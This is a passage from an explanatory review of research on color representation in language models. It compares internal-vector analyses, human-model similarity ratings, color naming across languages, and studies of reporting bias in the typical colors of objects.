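Loyola and colleagues propose that the decline occurs because later layers compress their information into fewer directions to predict the next word, and so lose fine distinctions between colors. They measured this compression by effective rank, which is how many independent directions a layer's vectors spread across. Effective rank correlated with their measures of color structure at about 0.76 or higher for every combination of model and dataset.

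CKA itself may create some of this correlation. If two tables of n colors match only by chance, their average score is:

√(D₁ × D₂) / (n − 1)

Here D is the squared sum of a centered table's diagonal, divided by the sum of all its squared entries. It is larger when the similarities spread across more directions. In the example with four colors, D is about 1.5 for the color space and 3 for the model with no color structure, which gives the score of 0.71. A layer with a higher effective rank therefore tends to score higher by chance, particularly in small samples. In every model, the correlation was strongest for the Munsell chips, the smallest of the three datasets.

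### Structure shared across languages

Loyola and colleagues also used CKA to compare languages. They took colors that people had described in two languages, made one table of similarities from each language's descriptions, and measured how well the tables matched. In the text-only models, the average score across language pairs ranged from 0.60 to 0.71 at layer 0 and from 0.29 to 0.56 at the final layer. Both ranges are well above the scores for alignment with CIELAB. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn a structure of color language that is partly shared across languages, but not the structure of color perception.

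The contrast may be smaller than it appears from these numbers. In the ten-language collection, the Portuguese descriptions cover only 159 colors, so any comparison between Portuguese and another language uses at most 159, and small tables raise the score. Repeated words also affect the comparison. If English and Korean speakers group colors similarly, words will repeat in similar patterns in both languages.

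PaliGemma2 offers a limited test of whether training on images changes this structure. It is best compared with Gemma-2-2B, the model Google built it on. PaliGemma2's match across languages was slightly lower than Gemma-2-2B's at layer 0 (0.56 against 0.60), higher halfway through the model (0.54 against 0.44) and slightly higher at the end (0.34 against 0.30). The paper's tables of alignment with CIELAB omit PaliGemma2, so they do not show whether training on images brought the model closer to human color perception.

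### Why the 2026 studies reach different conclusions

Singh and Chopra emphasize how closely models can match human color structure, while Loyola and colleagues stress that the match is weak. Both groups tested models from some of the same families, so the difference probably has more to do with the experiments than with the models.

Some of the mismatch with CIELAB comes from the ambiguity of phrases like "shark skin", which could refer to many shades, whereas a hex code specifies an exact color. The 14 colors in the human ratings also vary mainly in hue, so a model can match the ratings well by getting the hue circle right. Loyola and colleagues' descriptions cover almost the full range of lightness and include many dull colors.

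The choice of token also matters a great deal. Loyola and colleagues repeated part of their analysis using the last token's vector, as Singh and Chopra had, instead of the average. Llama-3.1-8B's peak rose from 0.21 to 0.24 and moved from layer 0 to layer 3, while Mistral-7B's peak fell from 0.22 to 0.04. A researcher who used only the last token might therefore conclude that Llama has color structure and Mistral has almost none.

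The differences in reference data and in measures would both shift the results in the same direction. Singh and Chopra compared models with human ratings, while Loyola and colleagues used CIELAB, which matches such ratings imperfectly. Procrustes analysis also compares maps already flattened to two dimensions, which removes much of the variation in the vectors unrelated to color, whereas CKA includes all of it. Testing both kinds of input on the same models with the same reference data would help show which of these differences matters most.

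The studies do agree that alignment declines toward the output, and this also happens in many models that process images. *Beyond Color Geometry* compared eleven image encoders, which turn pictures into vectors, with a model of how people assign colors to overlapping categories. Alignment declined toward the output in all of them except the two masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in missing parts of images. That task requires reproducing colors, so color information remains useful in the last layers. The final layers of a language model predict the next word, which seldom depends on fine differences between colors. This explanation fits both results, but the image encoders also differed in their training data and other respects.

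### Whether models use the structure

As with the linear mapping from 2021, finding this structure does not show that a model uses it. Loyola and colleagues approached this question with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's vectors. One probe classified descriptions as referring to a warm or a cool color, a task where guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time. The probe was right 96.7 percent of the time with vectors from layer 6 of Mistral-7B and 95.0 percent with vectors from layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B.

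A probe can classify descriptions as warm or cool well even where CKA is low, because it can rely on the few directions that separate the two. The task is also easy when the description contains a word like "red" or "blue".

The evidence is weak for Loyola and colleagues' claim that alignment with CIELAB predicts how well probes perform. They calculated 120 correlations between measures of alignment and accuracy on color tasks, and 15 were statistically significant, compared with about 6 expected by chance at the usual 5 percent threshold. They highlight a correlation of 0.70 for the warm/cool task in Llama-3.1-8B, but its p-value of 0.035 implies that it was calculated from only about nine layers. They also say that Mistral's accuracy peaks at the same layer as its alignment, but its alignment is highest at layer 0 in the size-matched scores.

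Even a strong correlation would leave open whether the model uses this information. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, represents the months in a circle. But Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that it answers "What month is six months after August?" by ordinary addition, not by moving halfway around the circle. It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the model's internal state from the question about months into an unrelated addition problem, the model tended to answer 14.

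Other structures do affect a model's answers. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) studied questions about dates, times and durations. Adding noise to the parts of the vectors that contained the structure worsened the models' answers, while the same amount of noise in random directions had almost no effect. Researchers therefore have to test whether a model uses a structure for each concept and task.

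Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of color structure so far in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B about 900 prompts that each contained a hex code and ended just before the name of the color. At layer 19 of 32, the model's internal vectors for these prompts formed a curved surface, with hue running around it and lightness as another dimension. They grouped the vectors by hue and averaged each group. Then, while the model was running on a single prompt, they shifted its vector step by step from one average to the next. The probabilities of "red", "orange", "yellow" and other color names changed smoothly and predictably.

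This is much stronger evidence than a probe provides, because the intervention changed what the model was likely to write. It also shows that a layer well past the early peak can contain color information that affects the output. But the vector came from the point where the model was about to name a color, so it may have encoded the upcoming word as much as the color. Moving it toward the average for green would make "green" more likely in either case. A stricter test would shift the vector and then ask the model a different question, such as whether the color is closer to red or to yellow.

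The smooth change does not prove that the color scale is continuous either, because smooth changes at a late layer are compatible with separate categories earlier in the model. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, studied the circle that the days of the week form in the same model. When they moved a vector around this circle at layer 2, the output changed little near each day and quickly in between, as if the model had seven separate states. The same movement at layer 28 produced a smoother change. They also found that, across more than 30,000 excerpts of web text, the gaps between the days were essentially empty.

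Color might differ from the days of the week because hex codes specify shades between the named colors, and days have no clear equivalent. However, Bhalla and colleagues tracked only seven color names, too few to show whether the model uses finer shades.

*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a related intervention on models that process images. Using 60 photographs of objects in six colors, the researchers removed the vector for an object's true color from the model's internal state and inserted the vector for another color, so that the model might, for example, describe a red object as blue. The vectors came from artificial images with a single shade of each color, yet they also worked on photographs with varied lighting. Because these models learned from images, the result cannot show what text alone provides, but the same method could test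 whether a text-only model relies on its color vectors when it answers questions about objects.

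## Similarity judgments of models and people compared

Researchers can compare a model's similarity ratings directly with ratings from people who answered nearly the same question. These ratings are part of the model's output, whereas its internal color structure might have no effect on what it writes. The closest match to human ratings so far comes from GPT-4, which may have learned from images. The main experiments also gave the models colors as hex codes instead of words.

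### Fourteen colors from 1954

Marjieh and colleagues reused human ratings of 14 colors from a 1954 paper by the psychologist Gösta Ekman. They converted each color's wavelength into a screen color and then into a hex code. The match is approximate because screens cannot produce light of a single wavelength.

Their prompt explained the 0-to-1 scale and gave three examples from the human data:

| First color | Second color | Human rating |
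|---|---|---|
| #FF5700 (reddish orange) | #FF9B00 (orange) | 0.76 |
| #B3FF00 (yellow-green) | #00FF61 (green) | 0.45 |
| #FF0000 (red) | #00B2FF (sky blue) | 0.02 |

The model then rated a new pair. Marjieh and colleagues collected ten ratings for each pair from GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, averaged them, and correlated the averages with the human ratings.

The correlation between the models' and people's judgments of color similarity was 0.84 for GPT-4 and above 0.6 for the other two models. The GPT-4 figure comes from the version of the paper by Marjieh and colleagues published in 2024. Their 2023 preprint gives 0.89, but this is probably a copying error, because the preprint reports the same correlation and confidence interval for GPT-3.5's ratings of loudness. GPT-4 leads the earlier models on color in both versions.

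Color was among the domains where the models' similarity judgments correlated best with people's. The highest correlations were 0.92 for musical pitch and 0.89 for loudness. Correlations were lower for consonants (0.57), taste (0.54) and the timbre of instruments (0.42).

Multidimensional scaling turned GPT-4's color ratings into a recognizable color wheel. To fill in the wheel, the researchers added nine intermediate colors that only GPT-4 had rated. The wheel therefore shows how orderly the model's answers are, but the correlation better measures how well they match people's.

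Some psychologists object to treating similarity as distance. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes Amos Tversky's 1977 argument that human similarity judgments violate the mathematical rules for distances. A distance must be the same in both directions, but people might judge an unusual red to be more like pure red than pure red is like the unusual one. The color experiments use one number for each pair of colors, so they cannot show whether models' judgments are also asymmetric.

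### Matching colors without labels

A model that rated all blues as similar to one another and different from all reds could correlate highly with human judgments even if it mixed up the individual blues. In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2024), Genji Kawakita and colleagues used a stricter test. Their method matches the colors in two tables using only the pattern of distances, without color labels, and then counts how many colors it matched with themselves.

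An example with three colors shows how this works. Suppose that people rate the difference between red and orange as 0.2, between red and blue as 0.7, and between orange and blue as 0.9. A model has rated three colors whose labels are hidden, X, Y and Z. Its differences are 0.3 for X–Y, 0.6 for X–Z and 0.9 for Y–Z. There are six ways to match the colors. For each one, we can subtract the model's differences from the corresponding human ones, square the results and add them up:

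| Red | Orange | Blue | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Y | Z | 0.02 |
| Y | X | Z | 0.14 |
| X | Z | Y | 0.32 |
| Z | X | Y | 0.56 |
| Y | Z | X | 0.74 |
| Z | Y | X | 0.86 |

The first match is clearly the best. But if every difference in both tables were 0.6, all six matches would have a sum of zero, and the method could not choose among them. The method therefore depends on irregularities, because an evenly spaced color wheel would fit just as well after a rotation or a reflection.

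There are more than 10¹⁴⁴ ways to match 93 colors one to one, so a computer cannot try them all. Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport, the method Kawakita and colleagues used, allows partial matches and gradually improves them. It looks for the values of Γ that minimize this sum:

Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

Here Dᵢⱼ is the difference between colors i and j in one table, and D′ₖₗ is the difference between colors k and l in the other, with both tables scaled from 0 to 1. Γᵢₖ is the weight the method gives to matching i with k, and works like a probability. The sum covers every combination of i, j, k and l. A combination adds a lot to the sum only if the method matches i with k and j with l, and Dᵢⱼ and D′ₖₗ are far apart. For strict one-to-one matches, the formula gives the sums in the table above multiplied by a constant.

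The search can get stuck on a match that no small change improves. Kawakita and colleagues therefore ran it 500 times from random starting points, with an extra term that favors spreading the weights out and makes the search easier. They varied the strength of this term and kept the result with the lowest sum, excluding that term. A color counted as correctly matched if its largest weight was on the same color in the other table.

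### Ninety-three colors

The human participants, 426 with typical color vision and 257 with red-green color blindness, rated differences between colors on a scale from 0 to 7. The 93 colors form 4,278 pairs, so each person rated only a small share of them, and the researchers averaged the ratings within each group. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated every pair five times from hex codes, without any example ratings.

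Kawakita and colleagues also calculated the differences from two color spaces. One was the straight-line distance between the red, green and blue (RGB) values. The other was CIEDE2000, a more recent formula for differences in CIELAB. This is how well each one matched the people with typical vision:

| | Rank correlation | Colors matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% (85 of 93) |
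| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% (11 of 93) |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4.3% (4 of 93) |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% (5 of 93) |
| Chance | 0 | 1.1% (1 of 93) |

GPT-4 correlates only slightly better than CIELAB with human similarity judgments, but it correctly matches more than 20 times as many colors. GPT-3.5 has a lower correlation than CIELAB but still matches more colors. Its mistakes also tend to pair similar colors, while the best match for CIELAB often pairs colors that look quite different.

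The matching rate does not measure how much structure two tables share. If the best match rotates the whole color wheel, nearly every color will be matched incorrectly even though the two wheels are similar. CIELAB's matching rate of 4.3 percent therefore does not mean that it captures only 4.3 percent of human color similarity.

CIELAB fits these ratings imperfectly partly because CIEDE2000 was designed for small color differences, and most of the 93 colors differ a great deal. The rating scale also stops at 7, while calculated distances keep growing. This ceiling alone would not prevent a correct match. If CIELAB distances and human ratings put all the pairs in the same order, the correct match would have the lowest sum no matter how unevenly the distances were stretched. But the two orders are not exactly the same, and the stretching affects how much each disagreement counts. This might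 give an advantage to the GPT models, which used the same 0-to-7 scale as people.

GPT-4's 91.4 percent is higher than the rate for matching two groups of people in a related test. *Is my “red” your “red”?* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly drew two separate groups of 128 people from the same pool of participants with typical vision and matched the groups' ratings. On average, the method matched 51 percent of the colors correctly. The correct color was among the top three candidates 83 percent of the time and among the top five 94 percent.

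This does not mean that GPT-4 represents typical human vision better than people do. Each person rated at most 162 pairs, so a group of 128 provides fewer than five ratings per pair on average. Kawakita and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the average for all 426 people, which is much less noisy. The 2025 study also fitted a statistical model to the ratings before matching them. Its results mainly show that random variation in ratings can greatly reduce the matching rate, which might also partly explain GPT-3.5's low score.

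GPT-4 closely matches only people with typical color vision. Its ratings correlated at 0.67 with those of the color-blind group, but the method correctly matched only one of the 93 colors between them. The method also did poorly between the two human groups, matching 7 colors correctly.

### What a hex code gives away

As in the studies of internal vectors, a model given hex codes could compare them by arithmetic without having learned which colors look alike. The RGB baseline tests this most directly. GPT-4's ratings match human ratings much better than the distance between RGB values does, which would not happen if the model only measured that distance. They also match better than CIELAB does. The evidence is weaker for GPT-3.5, whose correlation with human ratings is only 0.02 higher than RGB's and which matches 11 colors, compared with 5 for RGB.

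But these baselines rule out only two formulas. A model could convert each code into hue, saturation and brightness by a standard calculation and then give more weight to hue. When Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain its ratings, each of these attributes appeared in about a third of its explanations. This is consistent with such a calculation, though a model's explanations are weak evidence of how it produced its ratings. GPT-4's ratings also correlate more strongly with the two color spaces than GPT-3.5's do, perhaps because GPT-4 is better at decoding the numbers. Testing more formulas, including some with weights fitted to human ratings, would make the baselines more convincing.

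Choosing a formula that approximates human vision would still require some knowledge from text. But that knowledge might come from color science and programming manuals rather than from how people use color words in ordinary writing.

Marjieh and colleagues also replaced each hex code with the name of a similar color, such as "azure", "lawn green" or "amber", and GPT-4's correlation with the human ratings fell only from 0.84 to 0.79. This is good evidence that the model does not need codes in the prompt. However, GPT-4 might have recalled the codes and done arithmetic on them, because the names came from a website that pairs them with hex codes, and some, such as "vivid gamboge" and "orange (Pantone)", are rare outside such lists. Using ordinary color words would make such recall less likely.

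In another version of the experiment, 17 participants looked at the 14 colors and wrote short tags for each, and GPT-4 rated the colors' similarity from these tags alone. The correlation fell to 0.53, so some color structure remains when GPT-4 has only people's descriptions. However, the participants could see the colors and were free to use color words as tags. As with the chip names in the 2021 study, part of the match may come from the people who supplied the words.

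### Naming colors in English and Russian

A formula applied to a hex code gives the same result whatever language the question is in, but languages differ in how their color names divide up colors. Russian, for example, has separate everyday words for darker blue (*siniy*) and lighter blue (*goluboy*).

Marjieh and colleagues gave the GPT models the hex codes of 330 Munsell colors, and asked them to choose the best name for each from a list of 15. They did this in English and in Russian. For comparison, 103 English speakers and 51 Russian speakers looked at the colors and chose from the same lists. The table gives the number of colors for which each Russian word was the most common choice:

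| Russian word | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| *siniy* (blue) | 29 | 18 |
| *goluboy* (light blue) | 26 | 33 |
| *fioletovyy* (violet) | 32 | 27 |
| *lilovyy* (lilac) | 18 | 20 |

Like the Russian speakers, GPT-4 divided both blue and purple into lighter and darker regions. GPT-3.5 similarly separated light blue from dark blue, which suggests that a model can learn this distinction without images.

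The researchers used the adjusted Rand index to measure how well the boundaries agreed. For every pair of colors, the index checks whether people and the model agree that the two have the same name or different names. It then corrects for chance, so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random naming would produce.

| | English | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
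| GPT-3 | 0.39 | 0.35 |

The English speakers' names agreed much better with those from an earlier laboratory study, at 0.73 to 0.75. GPT-4 made some conspicuous mistakes. In English, for example, "turquoise" was its most common name for 46 of the colors, but people's most common name for only 15.

GPT-4 named colors less accurately when the prompt gave coordinates in CIELAB or the related space CIELUV, but the same change had little effect on its similarity ratings. Marjieh and colleagues suggest that the models learned to name colors largely from web pages, where hex codes are common. If so, the models' success at naming comes partly from text that places color names next to hex codes.

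The results also don't show whether asking in Russian changes how GPT-4 represents the colors or only which names it applies to them. Collecting similarity ratings in both languages would be one way to find out. If Russian changes the representation, GPT-4 should rate a *siniy* color and a *goluboy* color as less similar when the question is in Russian.

Another approach measures how efficiently a set of color names works. A language with many color terms lets people communicate colors precisely, but its vocabulary is more complex. Human languages strike a nearly optimal balance between the two. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that color terms elicited from language models come close to the same optimum. The review also reports that models' representations preserve the boundaries of human categories in general but lose finer distinctions that people make.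 GPT-3.5's results with the 93 colors look similar, since the model tended to confuse neighboring colors.

Models that process images don't always name colors as people do. In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) found that one such model, JanusPro, correctly named 98 percent of the clearest examples of basic colors. On the full set of 330 Munsell colors, its names matched those from computational models of human naming only about 81 percent of the time.

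Gomez-Villa and colleagues also showed the models 957 colors and asked for names in ten languages. All the models shared 21 terms in English and 22 in Chinese, but only 13 in Spanish and 6 or 7 in French, Italian and Portuguese. They attribute these differences to unequal amounts of training data. When they changed the size of one model's language model but kept its image-processing part the same, its color names changed. This suggests that even in models that receive pictures, color naming depends partly on what the model has learned from language.

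### Whether the models had read the answers

Ekman's ratings have been in print for decades, and a 1980 paper in *Science* reproduced them. A language model's training data might therefore include the correct answers. To use them, the model would have to match the hex codes in the prompt to Ekman's wavelengths, which is possible but not straightforward.

Marjieh and colleagues addressed this concern by collecting new human ratings for musical pitch and consonants. No model could have memorized these, yet GPT-4's ratings correlated with them at 0.92 for pitch and 0.57 for consonants. Ratings from two halves of the human participants correlated at 0.95 and 0.63, so GPT-4's ratings matched people's nearly as well as people's matched one another's. GPT-4 also did well on pitch when the researchers shifted each frequency slightly so that it no longer matched a standard musical note.

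These results show that GPT-4 can produce humanlike ratings without exposure to the human ones, but color might be different. The 93-color data are more relevant. Kawakita and colleagues collected these ratings themselves and described them in a 2023 preprint, and they tested a March 2023 version of GPT-4, so the model is unlikely to have learned thousands of average ratings from this dataset. Their prompt also contained no human ratings that the model could copy or use to adjust its scale.

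### How much depends on GPT-4

Learning about color from images is harder to rule out for GPT-4. However, its improvement over previous models was no larger for color than for pitch, where images should be of little use. Better arithmetic might explain both improvements, because the prompts gave pitches and colors as numbers. It would not explain the similar gain for taste, where the prompts used the names of flavors.

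Showing GPT-4 the colors instead of giving it their hex codes did not bring its similarity judgments closer to people's. When Marjieh and colleagues showed two colored squares side by side to a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, its ratings had a correlation of 0.77 with human ratings, compared with 0.84 for hex codes. The comparison somewhat favors hex codes, because in the image test GPT-4 gave only one rating per pair and received no examples. Kawakita and colleagues also found a slightly lower matching rate with images than with codes. GPT-4 therefore does not need to see the colors when it rates them, but images in its training data could still have affected how it interprets the codes.

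Text-only models avoid this uncertainty, but their results are more modest. On the 14 colors, the average correlation for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 was about 0.69. On the 93 colors, GPT-3.5's correlation was 0.62 and it matched 11 colors. These results suggest that a model can learn the broad arrangement of colors from text, but provide little evidence that it can learn each color's exact position. GPT-3.5 is generally weaker than GPT-4, so it may have missed information in its training text.

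A good test would have a strong text-only model rate the similarity of the 93 colors, once from codes and once from ordinary color names. In the closest recent studies, Singh and Chopra used codes and Loyola and colleagues used descriptions, but both examined internal vectors rather than ratings.

Language may also help models that learn from pictures. *Beyond Color Geometry* describes a 2025 study in which Wickramanayaka and Oizumi compared 16 neural networks with human color ratings, using both correlations and label-free matching. CLIP, which learns to match pictures with their captions, came closest to the fine structure of the human ratings. The captions may be part of the reason, but a comparison of existing networks cannot separate the effect of captions from that of other differences in training.

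In an experiment described by Stanford (2025), researchers asked people and GPT-3.5 questions such as what color anger is, or what color the made-up word "gricker" is. The study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Can AI Truly Grasp Colorful Metaphors Without Seeing Color?*, reports that color-blind and color-seeing adults gave very similar answers. GPT's answers were consistent but differed considerably from those of both groups. In the 93-color experiment, GPT-4's similarity judgments matched those of people with typical vision far better than color-blind people's did. The two experiments used different models, but they suggest that a person can share other people's color associations without sharing their similarity judgments, and that a language model might do the reverse.

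## Linking color words to color codes and to objects

To notice that a blue banana is an unusual color, an observer has to recognize that it is blue and know that bananas are normally yellow. A system could have either ability without the other. Researchers have tested text-only models on versions of both by asking them to name colors from numeric codes and to give the typical colors of familiar objects.

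### Naming colors from examples

In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested whether a model shown labeled colors from one part of the color space can name colors in the rest of it. They used 367 color names, each with an RGB code of three numbers from 0 to 255. The prompt listed 63 of these pairs: three primary colors, three secondary colors and 57 others from the region around one of those six. A prompt might contain dozens of reds but only one blue. The model then had to name a new code from outside the region, such as the one for navy blue. The model's weights stayed fixed, so it could learn the task only from the prompt.

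GPT-3's top three answers included a correct one 34 percent of the time. The scoring was lenient, since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red". When Patel and Pavlick required the exact name, the score fell to 26 percent.

GPT-3 might have memorized some of the answers, because many web pages list color names beside their codes. Patel and Pavlick therefore also tested the models in "worlds" where the names had different codes. In a rotated world, they turned the whole set of points around an axis, which gives every color a new code but keeps all the distances between colors. In a scrambled world, they assigned the names to the codes at random. The example below uses a 90-degree rotation that changes each code (r, g, b) to (255 − g, r, b):

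| Name | Original code | Rotated code | Scrambled code |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | (255, 0, 0) | (255, 255, 0) | (255, 165, 0) |
| orange | (255, 165, 0) | (90, 255, 0) | (0, 0, 255) |
| yellow | (255, 255, 0) | (0, 255, 0) | (255, 0, 0) |
| blue | (0, 0, 255) | (255, 0, 255) | (255, 255, 0) |

In the rotated world, "red" has the code that normally belongs to yellow, so memorized codes would lead to wrong answers. But red is still 165 units from orange and 361 from blue. In the scrambled world, red is 90 units from blue and 397 from orange, so knowing that red resembles orange doesn't help.

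A model that relies on memorized codes should do well only in the original world. One that relies on relations among colors should do about equally well in the original and rotated worlds, and badly in the scrambled one. These are the top-three scores:

| Model | Parameters | Original | Rotated | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 14% | 11% | 12% |
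| GPT-2 | 774 million | 15% | 16% | 14% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 19% | 18% | 16% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 34% | 36% | 13% |

Only GPT-3's results suggest that it used relations among colors. It scored 13 percent in the scrambled world. Patel and Pavlick's baseline for picking color names at random rounds to zero, but later accounts sometimes treat the 13 percent as chance. *Representation in large language models* (2025), for example, uses it as a substitute for a chance level.

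Their paper also mentions that GPT-3's first answer was correct over 40 percent of the time. That matches GPT-3's score of 42 percent on an easier version of the test, in which the examples came from all over the color space. When the examples came from one region, its first answer was correct 23 percent of the time.

### What the rotated worlds rule out

*Representation in large language models* argues that a look-up table could hardly explain GPT-3's success in the rotated worlds. This is right if the table contains memorized color codes. GPT-3 also seems to have had little access to such a table, because it named only 7.3 percent of the colors correctly when given a code without examples.

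However, a simple rule could produce a similar pattern of scores. Suppose a program finds the example whose code is numerically closest to the new one and copies its name. Given the code for dark blue, it would probably answer "blue", which the lenient scoring accepts. Without any knowledge of color words, the program would do equally well in a rotated world, where the distances are the same, and badly in a scrambled one. Patel and Pavlick acknowledge that a coarse sense of which numbers are close together may be enough for their color task.

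The scores for exact names are better evidence against this explanation, because a program that copies names from the prompt cannot produce a name that isn't there. To answer "navy blue" in a rotated world, a model has to work out from the other examples which direction means "darker" and know that navy is a dark blue. GPT-3's top three answers included the exact name 26 percent of the time in the original world, 25 percent in the rotated worlds and 10 percent in the scrambled one.

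The 10 percent score is puzzling because, if all 304 remaining names were equally likely, three guesses would include the right one only about 1 percent of the time. Some of the test colors may have appeared among the examples, which would inflate all three scores. The difference between 25 and 10 percent still suggests that GPT-3 combined the examples with what it had learned about color names. A direct comparison with the copying program would show how much that knowledge contributed.

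GPT-3's mistakes were often reasonable, such as "wine" for dark red. On a scale where black and white are 442 units apart, the color it named was on average 96 units from the correct one, compared with 175 for color names chosen at random. Smaller models often failed to give a relevant word. Across the color task and similar tasks about directions, the smallest model's answers were words of the right kind 53 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for the largest.

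Size is the most obvious reason for GPT-3's advantage, but GPT-3's training data also differed from GPT-2's, so the results cannot show whether size alone produces the ability. They also cannot show at what size the ability appears, because GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2 model and no model of intermediate size was tested.

BERT's top-three score in the original world was only 10 or 11 percent, even after Patel and Pavlick trained it further on 67 examples. BERT's vectors have some color structure, so a model can evidently have such structure without being able to use it to name colors from codes.

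### Whether a code counts as contact with color

Philosophers call the connection between a word and the thing it refers to "grounding." Patel and Pavlick describe their task as a way to ground words, using RGB codes in place of the colors themselves. They hope that text alone can give a model most of the structure it needs, so that a few examples are enough to connect its words to the world.

Some philosophers have taken these results as evidence that models represent color. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) says the results suggest that the geometry of color terms in a language model may nearly match that of RGB space. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that language models may meet a condition for representing color richly, which is that similarities among their color concepts mirror similarities in what color experience represents.

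A model can match the structure of color codes without being in contact with colors. GPT-3 processes an RGB code as text, like the rest of its input. Engineers connected these codes to light by deciding how strongly a screen should shine for each number. A person in a dark room who learned to name colors from the readings of an instrument outside would be in contact with colors only through that instrument. GPT-3 had no such instrument, because the researchers typed in the codes.

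The experiment's most important practical implication is probably that the same model could name the colors of real objects, at least roughly, if a camera supplied the codes. This suggests that a text-only model needs a sensor and some examples more than it needs an arrangement of colors. But the similarity experiments with 93 colors showed that RGB distances match perceived differences only approximately, so success at this task is weaker evidence that a model has the structure of human color perception.

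### The typical color of a banana

People seldom mention what everyone already knows, such as the normal color of a banana, a tendency called reporting bias. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) found that "green banana" appears 4.32 times as often as "yellow banana" in a large collection of books. If counts of these two phrases were the only evidence, the estimated share of green bananas would be about 81 percent.

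To measure the effect of this bias, Paik and colleagues asked online workers how often 521 familiar objects appear in each of 11 basic colors. They divided the objects into 198 with one typical color (such as carrots), 208 with a few (such as apples) and 115 that could be almost any color (such as cars). In the books, a color word came before the object's name 5.6 percent of the time for objects with one typical color, 9.7 percent for those with a few and 20.3 percent for those that could be almost any color. People therefore mention color less often when it is predictable.

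The most common color in these phrases was correct for only 43.9 percent of the single-color objects. Text-only models did no better when Paik and colleagues asked them to complete sentences such as "Most bananas are". The best scores were 42.9 percent for RoBERTa, 40.4 percent for GPT-2 and 34.3 percent for ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. Overall, the models' answers were closer to the colors in the text than to people's ratings.

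In 2020, Vered Shwartz and Yejin Choi studied reporting bias in BERT and RoBERTa and found that the models overestimated how common rare events and actions are. In part of the study, the models filled in the missing color in sentences such as "The ... banana is tasty". Shwartz and Choi took the correct answers from two-word phrases in Wikipedia, which, as Paik and colleagues point out, have the same bias. Paik and colleagues therefore collected their answers from people.

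### How larger models overcame reporting bias

In 2021, it was reasonable to think that reporting bias set a limit on what models could learn from text. A year later, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, gave the same test to GPT-3 and to PaLM, a large text-only model from Google. These are the results for the single-color objects when the prompt included five examples:

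| Model | Parameters | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (smallest) | about 350 million | 19.7% |
| GPT-3 | about 1.3 billion | 32.3% |
| GPT-3 | about 6.7 billion | 53.5% |
| GPT-3 (largest) | about 175 billion | 82.3% |
| PaLM (smallest) | 8 billion | 53.0% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 73.2% |
| PaLM (largest) | 540 billion | 80.8% |

The largest models did nearly twice as well as the phrase counts. Their scores probably understate how much they had learned about color, because Liu and colleagues examined ten of PaLM's errors and considered only one a clear mistake (the answer that picnic baskets are red). The other nine seemed to result from ambiguous questions or problems with the dataset. Without examples in the prompt, the largest PaLM model scored only 53.0 percent. Some apparent gaps in color knowledge may therefore be failures to interpret the question.

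As the models grew, their answers also became more like people's, and eventually matched people's ratings better than they matched the phrase counts. Among GPT-3 models given five examples, the correlation with people across all 521 objects rose from 0.25 for the smallest model to 0.62 for the largest. The correlation with the phrase counts rose from 0.42 to 0.57, then fell slightly to 0.56.

It is less clear how the large models overcame the bias. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned typical colors from longer passages, which the phrase counts miss. The models may also have learned that "most" signals what is normal, and that writers seldom use it with unusual colors. Either way, the text contained the information, even though its most obvious statistics favored the wrong answer.

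These models are now several generations old, so their scores do not show the limit of what models can learn from text. *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings* (2025) notes that recent models handle color and other perceptual features better than those in the 2021 study.

Even a perfect score would show only that a model had learned which color word goes with each object. As Liu and colleagues point out, a model could do this without learning how the colors relate to one another. It might associate bananas with "yellow" but be unable to tell whether a given color sample is yellow or blue.

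### Matching colors to bananas, and to justice

*Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color-Concept Associations* (Mukherjee, Rogers and Schloss, 2024) tested GPT-4's knowledge of objects and color codes together. The researchers gave the model the hex codes of 71 colors from across CIELAB and asked how strongly it associated each one with each of 70 concepts, from bananas and carrots to justice and sleeping. They compared its 4,970 ratings with those of 720 people who had seen the colors on a screen.

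Across the 71 colors, GPT-4's ratings for bananas had a correlation of 0.84 with people's ratings. The task is close to a written version of the blue banana test, because the model has to know what color bananas are and which codes are near that color. However, the prompt asked directly how well the color fit the concept, so GPT-4 never had to notice anything wrong with a particular banana.

Across the 70 concepts, the correlation between GPT-4 and people averaged 0.67, compared with 0.93 between two halves of the human participants. Correlations for individual concepts ranged from 0.08 to 0.93. GPT-4 matched people best on concepts associated with a few specific colors. After the researchers controlled for this, whether a concept was concrete or abstract made no significant difference. GPT-4 could therefore do well on an abstract concept such as "love" if people mostly associate it with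 red and pink.

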